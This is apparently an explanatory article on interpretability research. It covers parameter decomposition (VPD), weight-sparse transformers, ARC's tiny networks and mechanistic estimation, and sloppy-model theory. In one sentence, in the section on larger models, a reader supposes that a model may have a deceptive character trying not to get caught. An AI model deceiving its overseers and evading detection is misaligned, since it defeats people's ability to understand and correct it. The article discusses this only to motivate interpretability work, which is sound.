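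This solution depends on B and C being in the same layer. If they were in different layers, their output weights would belong to different matrices, so no single piece could contain both, and VPD would have to count both as important. Bushnaq and colleagues can group pieces across matrices, but only after the decomposition is finished. They acknowledge that this makes their removal test stricter than it needs to be.

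In the same network, the frequency penalty makes training favour separate pieces for neurons A and D over a shared one. The input weights of A and D both read x1, so one piece could supply both neurons, but the network would need it on every input where x1 isn't zero. It would need each separate piece on only half the inputs. The importance penalty is the same either way, because the network needs one piece at a time. On eight inputs, half of them with positive x1, the frequency penalty is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 for the shared piece and log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 for the separate pieces together.

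Bushnaq and colleagues added this penalty after seeing pieces that did one job for strongly positive readings and an unrelated job for strongly negative ones. They justify the logarithm with an argument about description length. An error in a piece does harm every time the network uses that piece, so frequently used pieces must be specified more precisely, and the extra bits this takes grow with the logarithm of the frequency.

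### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed its 24 main weight matrices, which contain about 28 million of them. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into numbers and back. They allowed 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end. On average, the model needs 205 pieces per token, or 2.1% of those in use. Each piece of an MLP matrix consists of 3,840 numbers and each piece of an attention matrix of 1,536, so 205 pieces contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or 1% to 3% of the decomposed weights.

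The next table shows how well the model predicts text with only some of its pieces. The last column gives how much of its training the original model had completed when it predicted text equally well. For example, 12% means that the version is as good as the original was after 12% of its training.

| Version of the model | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
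| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A loss of 2.94 instead of 2.71 means that the typical probability of the correct token is about a fifth lower, so the pieces that VPD classifies as necessary are not quite sufficient. Because the loss falls slowly late in training, much of what the model learned in the last nine-tenths of its training may depend on pieces that VPD classifies as unnecessary.

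The adversarial test is harsher. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the adversary different numbers of steps to search for damaging masks:

| Adversary's steps | Divergence from the original's predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 possible tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So with 160 steps, the adversary can make the model far worse than blind guessing by altering only pieces that supposedly don't matter.

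Some failure of this kind is inevitable. Suppose 100 unused pieces each add a little noise to an output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. The total is zero, and with random masks it is typically about 0.03. An adversary that removes all the negative pieces raises it to 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to call these pieces important just because an adversary could select them so precisely, so they make it use the same values of r_c for all 128 texts in a test. Values tuned to the noise in one text should do little harm in the others. But this also makes it harder to attribute the results at 160 and 320 steps to noise. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is less robust than they'd like, and that they don't know how much robustness is enough.

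Individual pieces are fairly easy to interpret. In one test, a language model received several texts in which a piece was important and one in which it wasn't, and had to pick the odd one out. It did about as well with VPD's pieces as with ordinary transcoder features, once pieces with an importance below 0.1 were left out.

VPD also handles attention, which attribution graphs usually freeze. A head's attention score is the sum of contributions from pairs of pieces, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. If we ignore the adjustment for the distance between tokens, the score between tokens t and s is

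score(t, s) = Σ_(c,c′) (V_c·x_t)·(U_c·U_c′)·(V_c′·x_s).

In the model's second layer, one such pair makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Both pieces are necessary on almost all tokens (96.7% and 99.8%). Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces changed average attention very little. Studying each head separately would have revealed several copies of what looks like a single mechanism.

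The weakest result concerns repeatability. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD from five random starting points and matched each piece with the most similar one from another run. The write directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 and the read directions 0.52, compared with 0.13 before training. For transcoders trained in the usual way, the figure was 0.81. They argue that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and that they care more about matching its mechanisms than about getting the same pieces every time. That may be right, but it means that one run finds only one of several possible sets of parameters that matter.

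### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four of the model's MLPs with transcoders and measured how much the loss rose. With the usual training methods, VPD raised the loss less than either ordinary or cross-layer transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under all three ways of counting those parts. The comparison wasn't fair, however, because they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match activations at each layer.

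VPD's lead disappeared when the transcoders were trained on the final output too. This training was done in three ways. In the first, each transcoder received the original model's activations. In the second, it received activations that already contained the errors of the transcoders before it. In the third, each transcoder was trained alone, with the rest of the model unchanged. The table gives the rise in loss for ordinary transcoders and for VPD.

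| Method | Tested as trained (best result) | Tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained alone | 0.13 | 0.56 to 0.99, with all four together |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders outperform VPD under the conditions they were trained for but do worse under the others. The gap is largest for transcoders trained together, which had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors, something the original MLPs don't do. VPD gives nearly the same result under every condition because its pieces are parts of the original weights. The better transcoders are preferable for predicting text with few active parts, but VPD's consistency matters more for finding out how the original model works.

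VPD is also less prone to *feature splitting*, in which a larger transcoder replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of pieces available to VPD from half to four times the usual number, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the figure above). Transcoders with more features used nearly all of them. The removal requirement explains the difference, because if VPD split a mechanism into many overlapping pieces, the masks would often turn on several at once and their combined output would be far too large.

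A second test of splitting is less convincing. In a small transcoder, 57% of features had at least two close matches in a larger transcoder, compared with 2.7% of pieces for VPD. But VPD's pieces often match poorly from one run to the next, so its lower figure could partly reflect a lack of matches rather than less splitting.

### Tracing "her" through the pieces

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the pieces fixed and searched for the smallest set of them that could still produce this one prediction, again using random and adversarial masks. They found a set of 150 and drew an attribution graph between them.

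One of the two strongest paths starts at "princess", where pieces in the first layer's MLP detect that the word is female. Attention in the last layer carries this information to "lost", where a final piece makes "her" more likely. Removing that piece changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other path starts at "lost" and goes through the third layer's MLP, which responds to the verb by making pronouns more likely.

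They then repeated the search without random or adversarial masks, turning off everything outside the chosen set. This time six pieces were enough, and they lay almost exactly on the same two paths. With only these six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, well above the original model's. But when an adversary could turn the other pieces partly back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces promote "her" but don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words.

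A second case is a better answer to the objection that a network never meets an adversary in normal use. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues found a set of 158 pieces for this prediction, including five in the output of the second layer's attention. Removing those five from the original model lowers the probability to 0.015, so the model clearly depends on them. But if we run only the 158 pieces, removing the five leaves the probability at about 1. A search that turns everything else off would therefore discard them. Bushnaq and colleagues think this casts doubt on most of the circuits that other methods have found, because those methods rarely use an adversary.

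The larger sets also have problems. Even with all 150 pieces in place, an adversary can lower the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443. With only one prompt, there are no other texts to stop the adversary from exploiting noise. Bushnaq and colleagues limit the adversary to pieces that the model already needed for that prompt, but some of the 150 may still be included only because of unlikely combinations. They describe the two main paths and don't try to explain the rest.

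### Editing the weights

If a piece does only one job, we should be able to change that job by hand. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece in the third layer's MLP that matters mostly when the model processes the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that strongly promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

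Bushnaq and colleagues compared this manual edit with a small LoRA addition to the same matrix. LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed the model's other predictions more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. They admit they picked a task with unusually suitable pieces. The edit shows that they understood what this piece does, but it isn't yet a better way to change a model than LoRA.

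*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a post written at Goodfire, used the same decomposition to make the model worse at German. The author first rescaled 16 pieces, but this often ruined French, Spanish and Italian as well because most of the pieces, according to their labels, concerned foreign languages in general. Rescaling only the one piece labelled German, which meant training a single number, reduced the model to guessing on German text and left English, French and Spanish almost intact. LoRA often damaged the other languages because the author had asked only for English to be preserved.

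Training the single number took about 4 German tokens, compared with 32 for LoRA. The author calls this cheating in a sense, because the decomposition had already been trained on plenty of German. The model still got worse at Italian, and a closer look suggested that the piece wasn't purely German. But the labels helped the author find and fix a problem that wasn't apparent from the training data. The author didn't try the same thing with a sparse autoencoder, so it isn't clear that this needed a parameter decomposition.

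### Do explanations of single inputs add up?

Bushnaq and colleagues also insist on removal in any combination because they want to explain a model one input at a time and then merge the results. They argue that this fails without the third requirement. Someone could make up a separate component for every text in the training data, each built to give the right output for its own text and unrelated to how the model works, then add one last component so that they all sum to the original weights. The network would need only one component per text and its output would be perfect with all the others off, but the components would amount to a lookup table, useless on any new text.

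The third requirement rules this out, because turning on the components for other texts would ruin the output. Suppose instead that a set of components S₁ explains input x₁, another set S₂ explains x₂, and both meet the requirement. Then the two sets together must work on both inputs:

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂).

In the four-neuron network, A explains the output on (1, 1) and D explains it on (−1, 1). Together they compute 2·ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1), which gives the correct output on both inputs. If we instead explained the first output by y = 2·x1 and the second by y = −x1, each formula would be right for its own input, but their sum, y = x1, would give 1 and −1 instead of 2 and 1.

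The logic is sound, but the conclusion holds only as far as the decomposition is robust. Merging explanations is much gentler than an adversarial attack because it turns pieces fully on, which moves the model back towards the original. The loss of 2.84 under random masks is therefore encouraging. But Bushnaq and colleagues haven't merged explanations on any scale, and they say it is unclear whether this decomposition is robust enough. The closest they come is comparing two prompts. When they replaced the princess with a prince, 95 of the 150 pieces appeared again at the same word, including the path from "lost", while the pieces that carried femaleness were gone.

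A merged list of pieces would still not explain how they work together. Bushnaq and colleagues stress that attribution graphs, including their own, don't explain the computation. A graph records how strongly one part influenced another on a given input, but not the function that connects them. For example, if x1 and neuron A's activation are both 1, the edge between them is 1 whether A computes x1, ReLU(x1) or the absolute value of x1. When x1 is −1, these functions give −1, 0 and 1. We couldn't use the graph to work out the model's answer to a new input, or even to the same one, without running the model.

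This is a fair criticism of every attribution graph, although interventions can fill in part of what is missing. The swap from Texas to California, for example, showed what the later steps do with a different input. Parameter decomposition has the advantage that the chosen pieces can be run as a network, but running them only reproduces the answer. The hard part is at the MLP neurons, where many pieces feed into the same nonlinear function. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly measured how often pieces contribute strongly to the same neurons at the same time. Many of the strong overlaps were within groups of related pieces, or involved a few pieces that overlap with nearly everything. They consider this encouraging but far from conclusive.

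Similarly, they note that VPD looks for a short description of the parameters used on each input, which is only a stand-in for the short description of the computation that we want. They know of no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is. The description of the parameters also isn't very short yet. Picking one piece out of 9,972 takes about 13.3 bits, so naming the 205 pieces used for one token takes about 2,700 bits, before describing what they do.

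### Larger models

The published tests of parameter decomposition described here are still small, though Bushnaq and colleagues describe the method as more or less ready for models that people care about. The German experiment used the same 67-million-parameter model, and Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 Small for only two sentences. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 28 million parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 100,000 times as many.

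One obstacle is the amount of compute required. Judging by its listed dimensions, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million parameters, roughly 19 times the number being decomposed. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that larger models will need a larger importance network, and that deeper models may need more adversarial steps. They would also like to decompose a model for one kind of text at a time, which could take much less compute but would miss any part the model doesn't use on the chosen texts.

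A reader of their announcement raised a more basic worry, that the method relies on each piece mattering for only a few tokens. The most important mechanisms to understand, such as those behind a deceptive character trying not to get caught, might be active much of the time. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find pieces the model uses constantly, as it did for attention to recent tokens. But if a layer contained many mechanisms that were all used on every token, the method would have trouble telling them apart.

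## Is a network explained once few weights are left?

After parameter decomposition, a small language model still needs about 205 pieces per token, and nobody has explained how they all work together. Perhaps 205 is too many. Researchers could test this by studying networks with few nonzero weights. OpenAI has trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published networks with only 8 to 1,408 weights in total.

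### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, kept most weights at zero during training, whereas pruning usually deletes weights afterwards. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually lowered the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero at the end. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

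The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The nodes of these circuits are very small: a single neuron, one number inside an attention head, or one number read from or written to the residual stream. Each edge is one non-zero weight. The search works much like Edge Pruning, except that it switches off nodes instead of connections and replaces their activations with averages over the training data. It minimises

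task loss + k × (number of nodes kept),

where k sets how much a small circuit is worth. They aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which means that the circuit typically gives the right answer a probability of about 86%.

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model (an ordinary model with hardly any zero weights) that predicted code equally well. The sparse model's circuits were also necessary, because removing just the circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task.

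### Two circuits, closing strings and counting brackets

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in three steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the token that opens the string. One signals that there is a quotation mark. The other signals which kind, with a positive number for double and a negative number for single.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second signal to the end of the string.
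3. A positive signal there makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative one makes a single mark more likely.

The two neurons and the attention head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

A more complicated circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15 (these numbers are invented):

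| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit, and the model made them. For long lists, they confirmed this in the unpruned model. This is better evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the explanation predicted failures on inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit.

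However, they interpreted only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Their account of the bracket circuit also leaves out 59 neurons and attention channels with 1,217 connections. They doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without already knowing the task.

### Can pruning invent a circuit?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with small models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks, and results on a third were mixed. The circuits also looked easy to interpret, but Drori found several signs that they didn't show how the model works.

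Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task that the model had no reason to have learned. The circuit had to predict "is" after "when leo went to the woods," and "when" after the same words with a woman's name. It used about 30 nodes and was right more than 95% of the time. Predicting "he" or "she" correctly took about 10 nodes.

The four-neuron network shows how this can happen. It outputs 2 on the input (1, 1), but we can make it output −3, −1, 0, 2, 3 or 5 by choosing which of neurons A, B and C to keep. A search over which parts to remove can therefore find a circuit for an answer that the full network never gives.

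Drori also tested sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In every example used for pruning, one person was male and the other female, so matching the first person's gender gave the same answer as choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model still chose the right pronoun 81% of the time, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that relied on that rule.

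Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that sparse training is. Drori also set removed nodes to zero instead of their averages, which made the circuits smaller and may be part of the problem. A researcher who had seen similar failures with parameter decomposition replied to the post, recommending an adversarial test like VPD's. Nobody in the discussion had yet checked whether sparse models still have much smaller circuits under that stricter test.

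### What single weights do

Looking for a circuit requires choosing a task first. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided this by studying one weight at a time over general text. They set each weight to zero, noted where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

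To test a rule f, they removed the weight everywhere except where f applies, and calculated

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L_0) / (L_∅ − L_0).

L_0 is the original model's loss, L_∅ is the loss without the weight, and L_f is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule f applies. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only on digits leaves a rise of 0.0001. The recovery is then 90%. In the reverse test, the weight is restored everywhere except where the rule applies, which should recover very little. A rule passed if recovery was at least 75% in the first test and at most 25% in the reverse test, and if the rule applied to no more than half of all tokens.

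The table shows how many of the non-zero weights they sampled had a rule that reliably passed on new text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, partly because more of the individual weights in a sparse model have an effect large enough to measure. But about 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model still have no reliable rule. The true figure may be lower, because the rules were short programs that mostly checked one or two neighbouring tokens and couldn't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person".

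Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. They applied the method to a neuron that is active on numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. Some of the weights mattered for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers, so "detects numbers" summarizes several narrower functions. To explain the neuron, someone would still have to work out how those functions combine and what later layers do with the result.

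### The price of sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. AI chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. The H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion otherwise, and computation with scattered non-zero weights mostly runs at the slower rate. Better software could help, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to catch up with dense ones.

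At a fixed number of non-zero weights, making the whole network larger improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. Keeping more non-zero weights made the model more capable but its circuits larger. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's announcement of the paper (2025), asked how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

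One possible way around this drawback is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations from one to the other at every layer. Training also pushed the output of mixtures of the two models, with some layers from each, towards the dense model's output. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These are early results on a four-layer model, and the sparse model is still a substitute for the dense one, so it could be wrong in the same ways as a transcoder.

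### A network with ten weights

ARC instead started with networks that are already tiny. It argues that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks trained on simple tasks. It has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

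These are recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time and use the same weights at each step. For inputs x_1 to x_n, the hidden neurons start at zero and are updated by

h_t = ReLU(W_hh·h_(t−1) + W_hi·x_t),

and the outputs are W_oh·h_n. The position with the largest output is the network's answer.

The version for two numbers has two hidden neurons and ten weights. ARC worked out how to set the weights by hand so that it is always right:

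W_hi = (1, −1), W_hh = [−1, 1; 1, −1], W_oh = [1, −1; −1, 1],

where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. On the input (3, 1), the calculation is:

1. After reading 3, the hidden neurons are ReLU(3, −3) = (3, 0).
2. After reading 1, they are ReLU(−3 + 1, 3 − 1) = ReLU(−2, 2) = (0, 2).
3. The outputs are (0 − 2, −0 + 2) = (−2, 2).

The second output is larger, so the network correctly picks the second number, 1, as the second-largest.

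We can also show that this works for every pair. Whatever the signs of the two numbers, the hidden neurons end up as ReLU(x_2 − x_1) and ReLU(x_1 − x_2). The outputs are therefore x_2 − x_1 and x_1 − x_2, and the positive output marks the smaller number.

In the trained network, the difference between the outputs is a·x_1 − b·x_2, where a and b are positive and depend on which neurons are active. In four of the six cases, the network is right as long as the correct one of a and b is larger. In the other two, a and b would have to be equal for the network to always be right, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore makes a mistake only when x_1 and x_2 are extremely close, which happens about once in 13,000 pairs.

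### Estimating behaviour without running the network

ARC counts this as an explanation because it predicts the network's accuracy from its weights. ARC calls such a prediction a *mechanistic estimate*. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and counting the mistakes. Measuring an error rate of 1 in 13,000 by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs, whereas the mechanistic estimate took a handful of calculations.

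For another example, suppose the four-neuron network's inputs, x1 and x2, are independent and follow the standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of ReLU(x) is then 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, for each of the four neurons. We can calculate the average output as (2 + 3 − 3 + 1) × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 without running the network. An estimate from running it on 100 random inputs would typically be wrong by about 0.1.

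The difference matters most for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions are all met, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can multiply the probabilities and get 10^−18. It would take about 10^18 random samples to observe the catastrophe once.

ARC expects explanations of large networks to be in a formal language for an algorithm to use, and doesn't require that a person can understand them. They might be as long as the network itself and just as hard to read. Nearly all the research described so far has a different aim.

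### Surprise accounting

ARC also wants to know when an explanation is complete. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit. An explanation is more surprising the more it relies on facts that could easily have been otherwise.

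ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random, but its output is TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

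With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin landing heads. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three times out of four, so noticing the OR removes more than half of the surprise. The last explanation shows that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers. One of them must be TRUE, so the OR is always TRUE.

For the trained network with ten weights, ARC counted these facts:

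| Fact checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a and b is larger, in four cases | 4 |
| That a and b agree to 1 part in 2,048, in two cases (11 bits each) | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Training that in effect picks one network out of 2^40 uses 40 bits. ARC thinks 40 bits of optimisation is plausible here because training probably had to make a and b nearly equal, but ARC has no separate measurement to confirm the figure.

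The number of bits also depends on which alternatives we consider. Identifying a gate as an OR takes 1 bit if it could only be an AND or an OR, but 2 bits if there are four possible kinds of gate.

### From 32 weights to 432

The network for three numbers has four hidden neurons and 32 weights, and it is right 98.5% of the time. An explanation that checked every case separately would already be too long, so ARC used approximate symmetries to treat similar cases together. Its estimate was about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it is about the ten-weight network.

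The next network that ARC studied closely takes ten numbers as input and has 16 hidden neurons. Its accuracy is 95.3%. ARC couldn't fully explain it, even though it has only 432 weights.

Part of it is easy to understand. Neurons 2 and 4 have few strong connections, and together they keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of both neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 takes ReLU(new number − that sum). With the inputs 3, 5 and 4, this gives:

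| New number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Three more neurons use these two to compute roughly what the largest number would be without one particular recent position, or how far the latest number falls short of the maximum. This is useful because the largest number left after removing the maximum is the second-largest. ARC used the idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99% of the time.

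ARC then got stuck for three reasons. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections. ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its handmade network. Its descriptions are also only approximate, with larger errors for more complicated neurons. The handmade network makes about 1 mistake in 100, while the trained one makes nearly 5 in 100, so understanding the handmade network doesn't explain most of the trained network's mistakes. By comparison, running the trained network on 1,000 random lists would typically estimate its accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points.

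Several readers of ARC's post tried to explain the network. One found that the activations of four neurons closely fitted a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network was always right when all but the two largest inputs were set to zero, and worked out which neurons are active at each step after a large input, which reduces the later steps to ordinary linear algebra. Removing almost any neuron badly reduced the accuracy, so there was little left to prune. Someone replied that this work seemed close to ARC's goal, but that the patterns would have to be deduced from the weights instead of observed by running the network.

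ARC has since made progress on an easier problem, estimating the average output of untrained networks with random weights. In May 2026, its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a mechanistic method that does this more efficiently than sampling. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes used less than a hundredth of the computation to reach the same accuracy. It tracks the approximate distribution of activations from layer to layer, starting from bell curves. Training can make activations depart from those curves in specific ways that the method doesn't yet track.

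A month later, ARC announced a contest to improve the method and encouraged contestants to use AI models. ARC said good estimates for trained networks were still challenging, "even for tiny models". There is little evidence so far on how much AI agents can help. One contestant recalled that OpenAI's Sol model had found no significant improvements by itself.

### Is full understanding too strict a standard?

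We can know a lot about a network without meeting ARC's standard. Gao and colleagues' account of the bracket circuit predicts new mistakes, but not the model's accuracy on all possible lists. ARC knows enough about the 432-weight network to build a more accurate one. Most people would count both as explanations, though incomplete ones.

ARC similarly considers formal proof too strict for large networks, because a proof has to allow for every way parts of a network might interact, including ways that make no difference in practice. A mechanistic estimate can instead assume that parts don't interact unless someone has found a reason to think they do. But if interactions that don't matter in practice are a good reason to relax the demand for proof, we can also ask whether an explanation needs to account for every bit.

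ARC replies that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model *fully* should be able to understand these networks first. This argument is convincing for full understanding, but it doesn't show that partial explanations are useless. How accurate an explanation must be depends on its purpose. Knowing about the averaging is enough to fix the bracket mistake, but an explanation with an error of several percentage points can't show that a model will fail less than once in a million uses.

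### Few weights or few connections?

Gao and colleagues' sparse models have between about 1 and 15 million non-zero weights, at least 2,000 times as many as the 432-weight network that ARC couldn't fully explain, but their circuits are easier to follow. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Gao and colleagues explained a few chosen behaviours and ARC wanted to account for everything its network does. Still, the number of connections each part has seems to matter more than the total number of weights. Each hidden neuron in ARC's network has 42 weights attached to it, about as many as connect all four main parts of the string-closing circuit to the rest of its model. The five neurons that ARC could describe are the ones with few strong connections.

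A weight count also leaves out how often the network uses each weight. The 432-weight network applies the same matrix at each of ten steps. Its 16 neurons can each be active or inactive at each step, which gives up to 2^160, or about 10^48, combinations, although most of them can never occur. Within any one combination, we could write the network as a linear formula. But the 432 weights take up only about 14,000 bits at 32 bits each, and no explanation longer than that can meet ARC's standard. Even at 1 bit per combination, checking them one by one would exceed the limit after about 14,000 combinations.

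So reducing a network to a few weights isn't enough to explain it. In the 432-weight network, nearly all the weights matter, but we don't yet know what they do together over ten steps. The sparse models show that reduction can still make it much easier to work out what weights do together, provided that it leaves each neuron with few connections and preserves the original network's computation.

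## Which difficulty is the deeper one?

Someone who can't tell which of a model's billions of weights matter may never get as far as ARC did with 432 weights. Some researchers therefore consider finding the relevant weights the deeper problem. Others think this problem may have no solution, or that something other than finding weights or tracing circuits limits our understanding.

### Do only a few combinations matter?

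The argument for putting relevance first goes roughly like this:

1. The behaviour of many complex systems depends on only a few combinations of their parameters.
2. A simpler model that keeps only those combinations behaves almost the same.
3. People can understand the simpler model even if they can't understand the original.

If this is true of neural networks, the main task is to find the right combinations, and tracing how they interact should be much easier afterwards.

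The first two premises come from research on "sloppy" models, which Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021) review in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*. Scientists often use models with tens to thousands of parameters, far more than their data can determine, and still make accurate predictions. Quinn and colleagues explain this with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a model's predictions change when we adjust its parameters. If the model makes predictions y_m, each measured with a random error of typical size σ, the entry for parameters i and j is

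g_ij = (1/σ²) · Σ_m (∂y_m/∂θ_i)·(∂y_m/∂θ_j).

Each eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of parameters. Moving the parameters a small distance s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the predictions by about s·√λ, in units of σ. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called *stiff*, and those with small ones are called *sloppy*.

One of their examples is the sum of two decaying quantities, such as the radiation from a mixture of two substances:

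y(t) = e^(−θ1·t) + e^(−θ2·t).

Suppose the decay rates are θ1 = 1 and θ2 = 1.2, and we measure the total at times 1, 2 and 3 with σ = 1. The matrix is then about [0.231, 0.172; 0.172, 0.130], with eigenvalues of about 0.36 and 0.0013. The stiff combination raises both rates together, and the sloppy one raises one rate while lowering the other. A step in the stiff direction changes the predictions about 17 times as much as an equal step in the sloppy direction. We can therefore measure how fast the total decays much better than we can tell the two rates apart.

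Quinn and colleagues found the same pattern in a neural network and in models of cell signalling, power grids, the early universe and much else. The eigenvalues span many orders of magnitude and are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. They also describe a method for removing sloppy combinations one at a time by taking them to a limit. For example, if θ2 becomes infinite, the second term disappears and leaves a model with one decay rate. In several fields, the reduced models matched simplified ones that experienced scientists had already devised.

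### Why sloppiness may not be enough

The eigenvalues depend on how we write the model down, because measuring a parameter in different units changes them. Quinn and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the whole range of predictions the model can make, which doesn't depend on the units. This range is also long in a few directions and extremely thin in the rest. They can prove that it must have this shape, but only for some models whose predictions change smoothly as an experimenter varies something like time or temperature. A language model's input is a string of separate tokens, and changing one can completely change the output, so the proof doesn't obviously apply.

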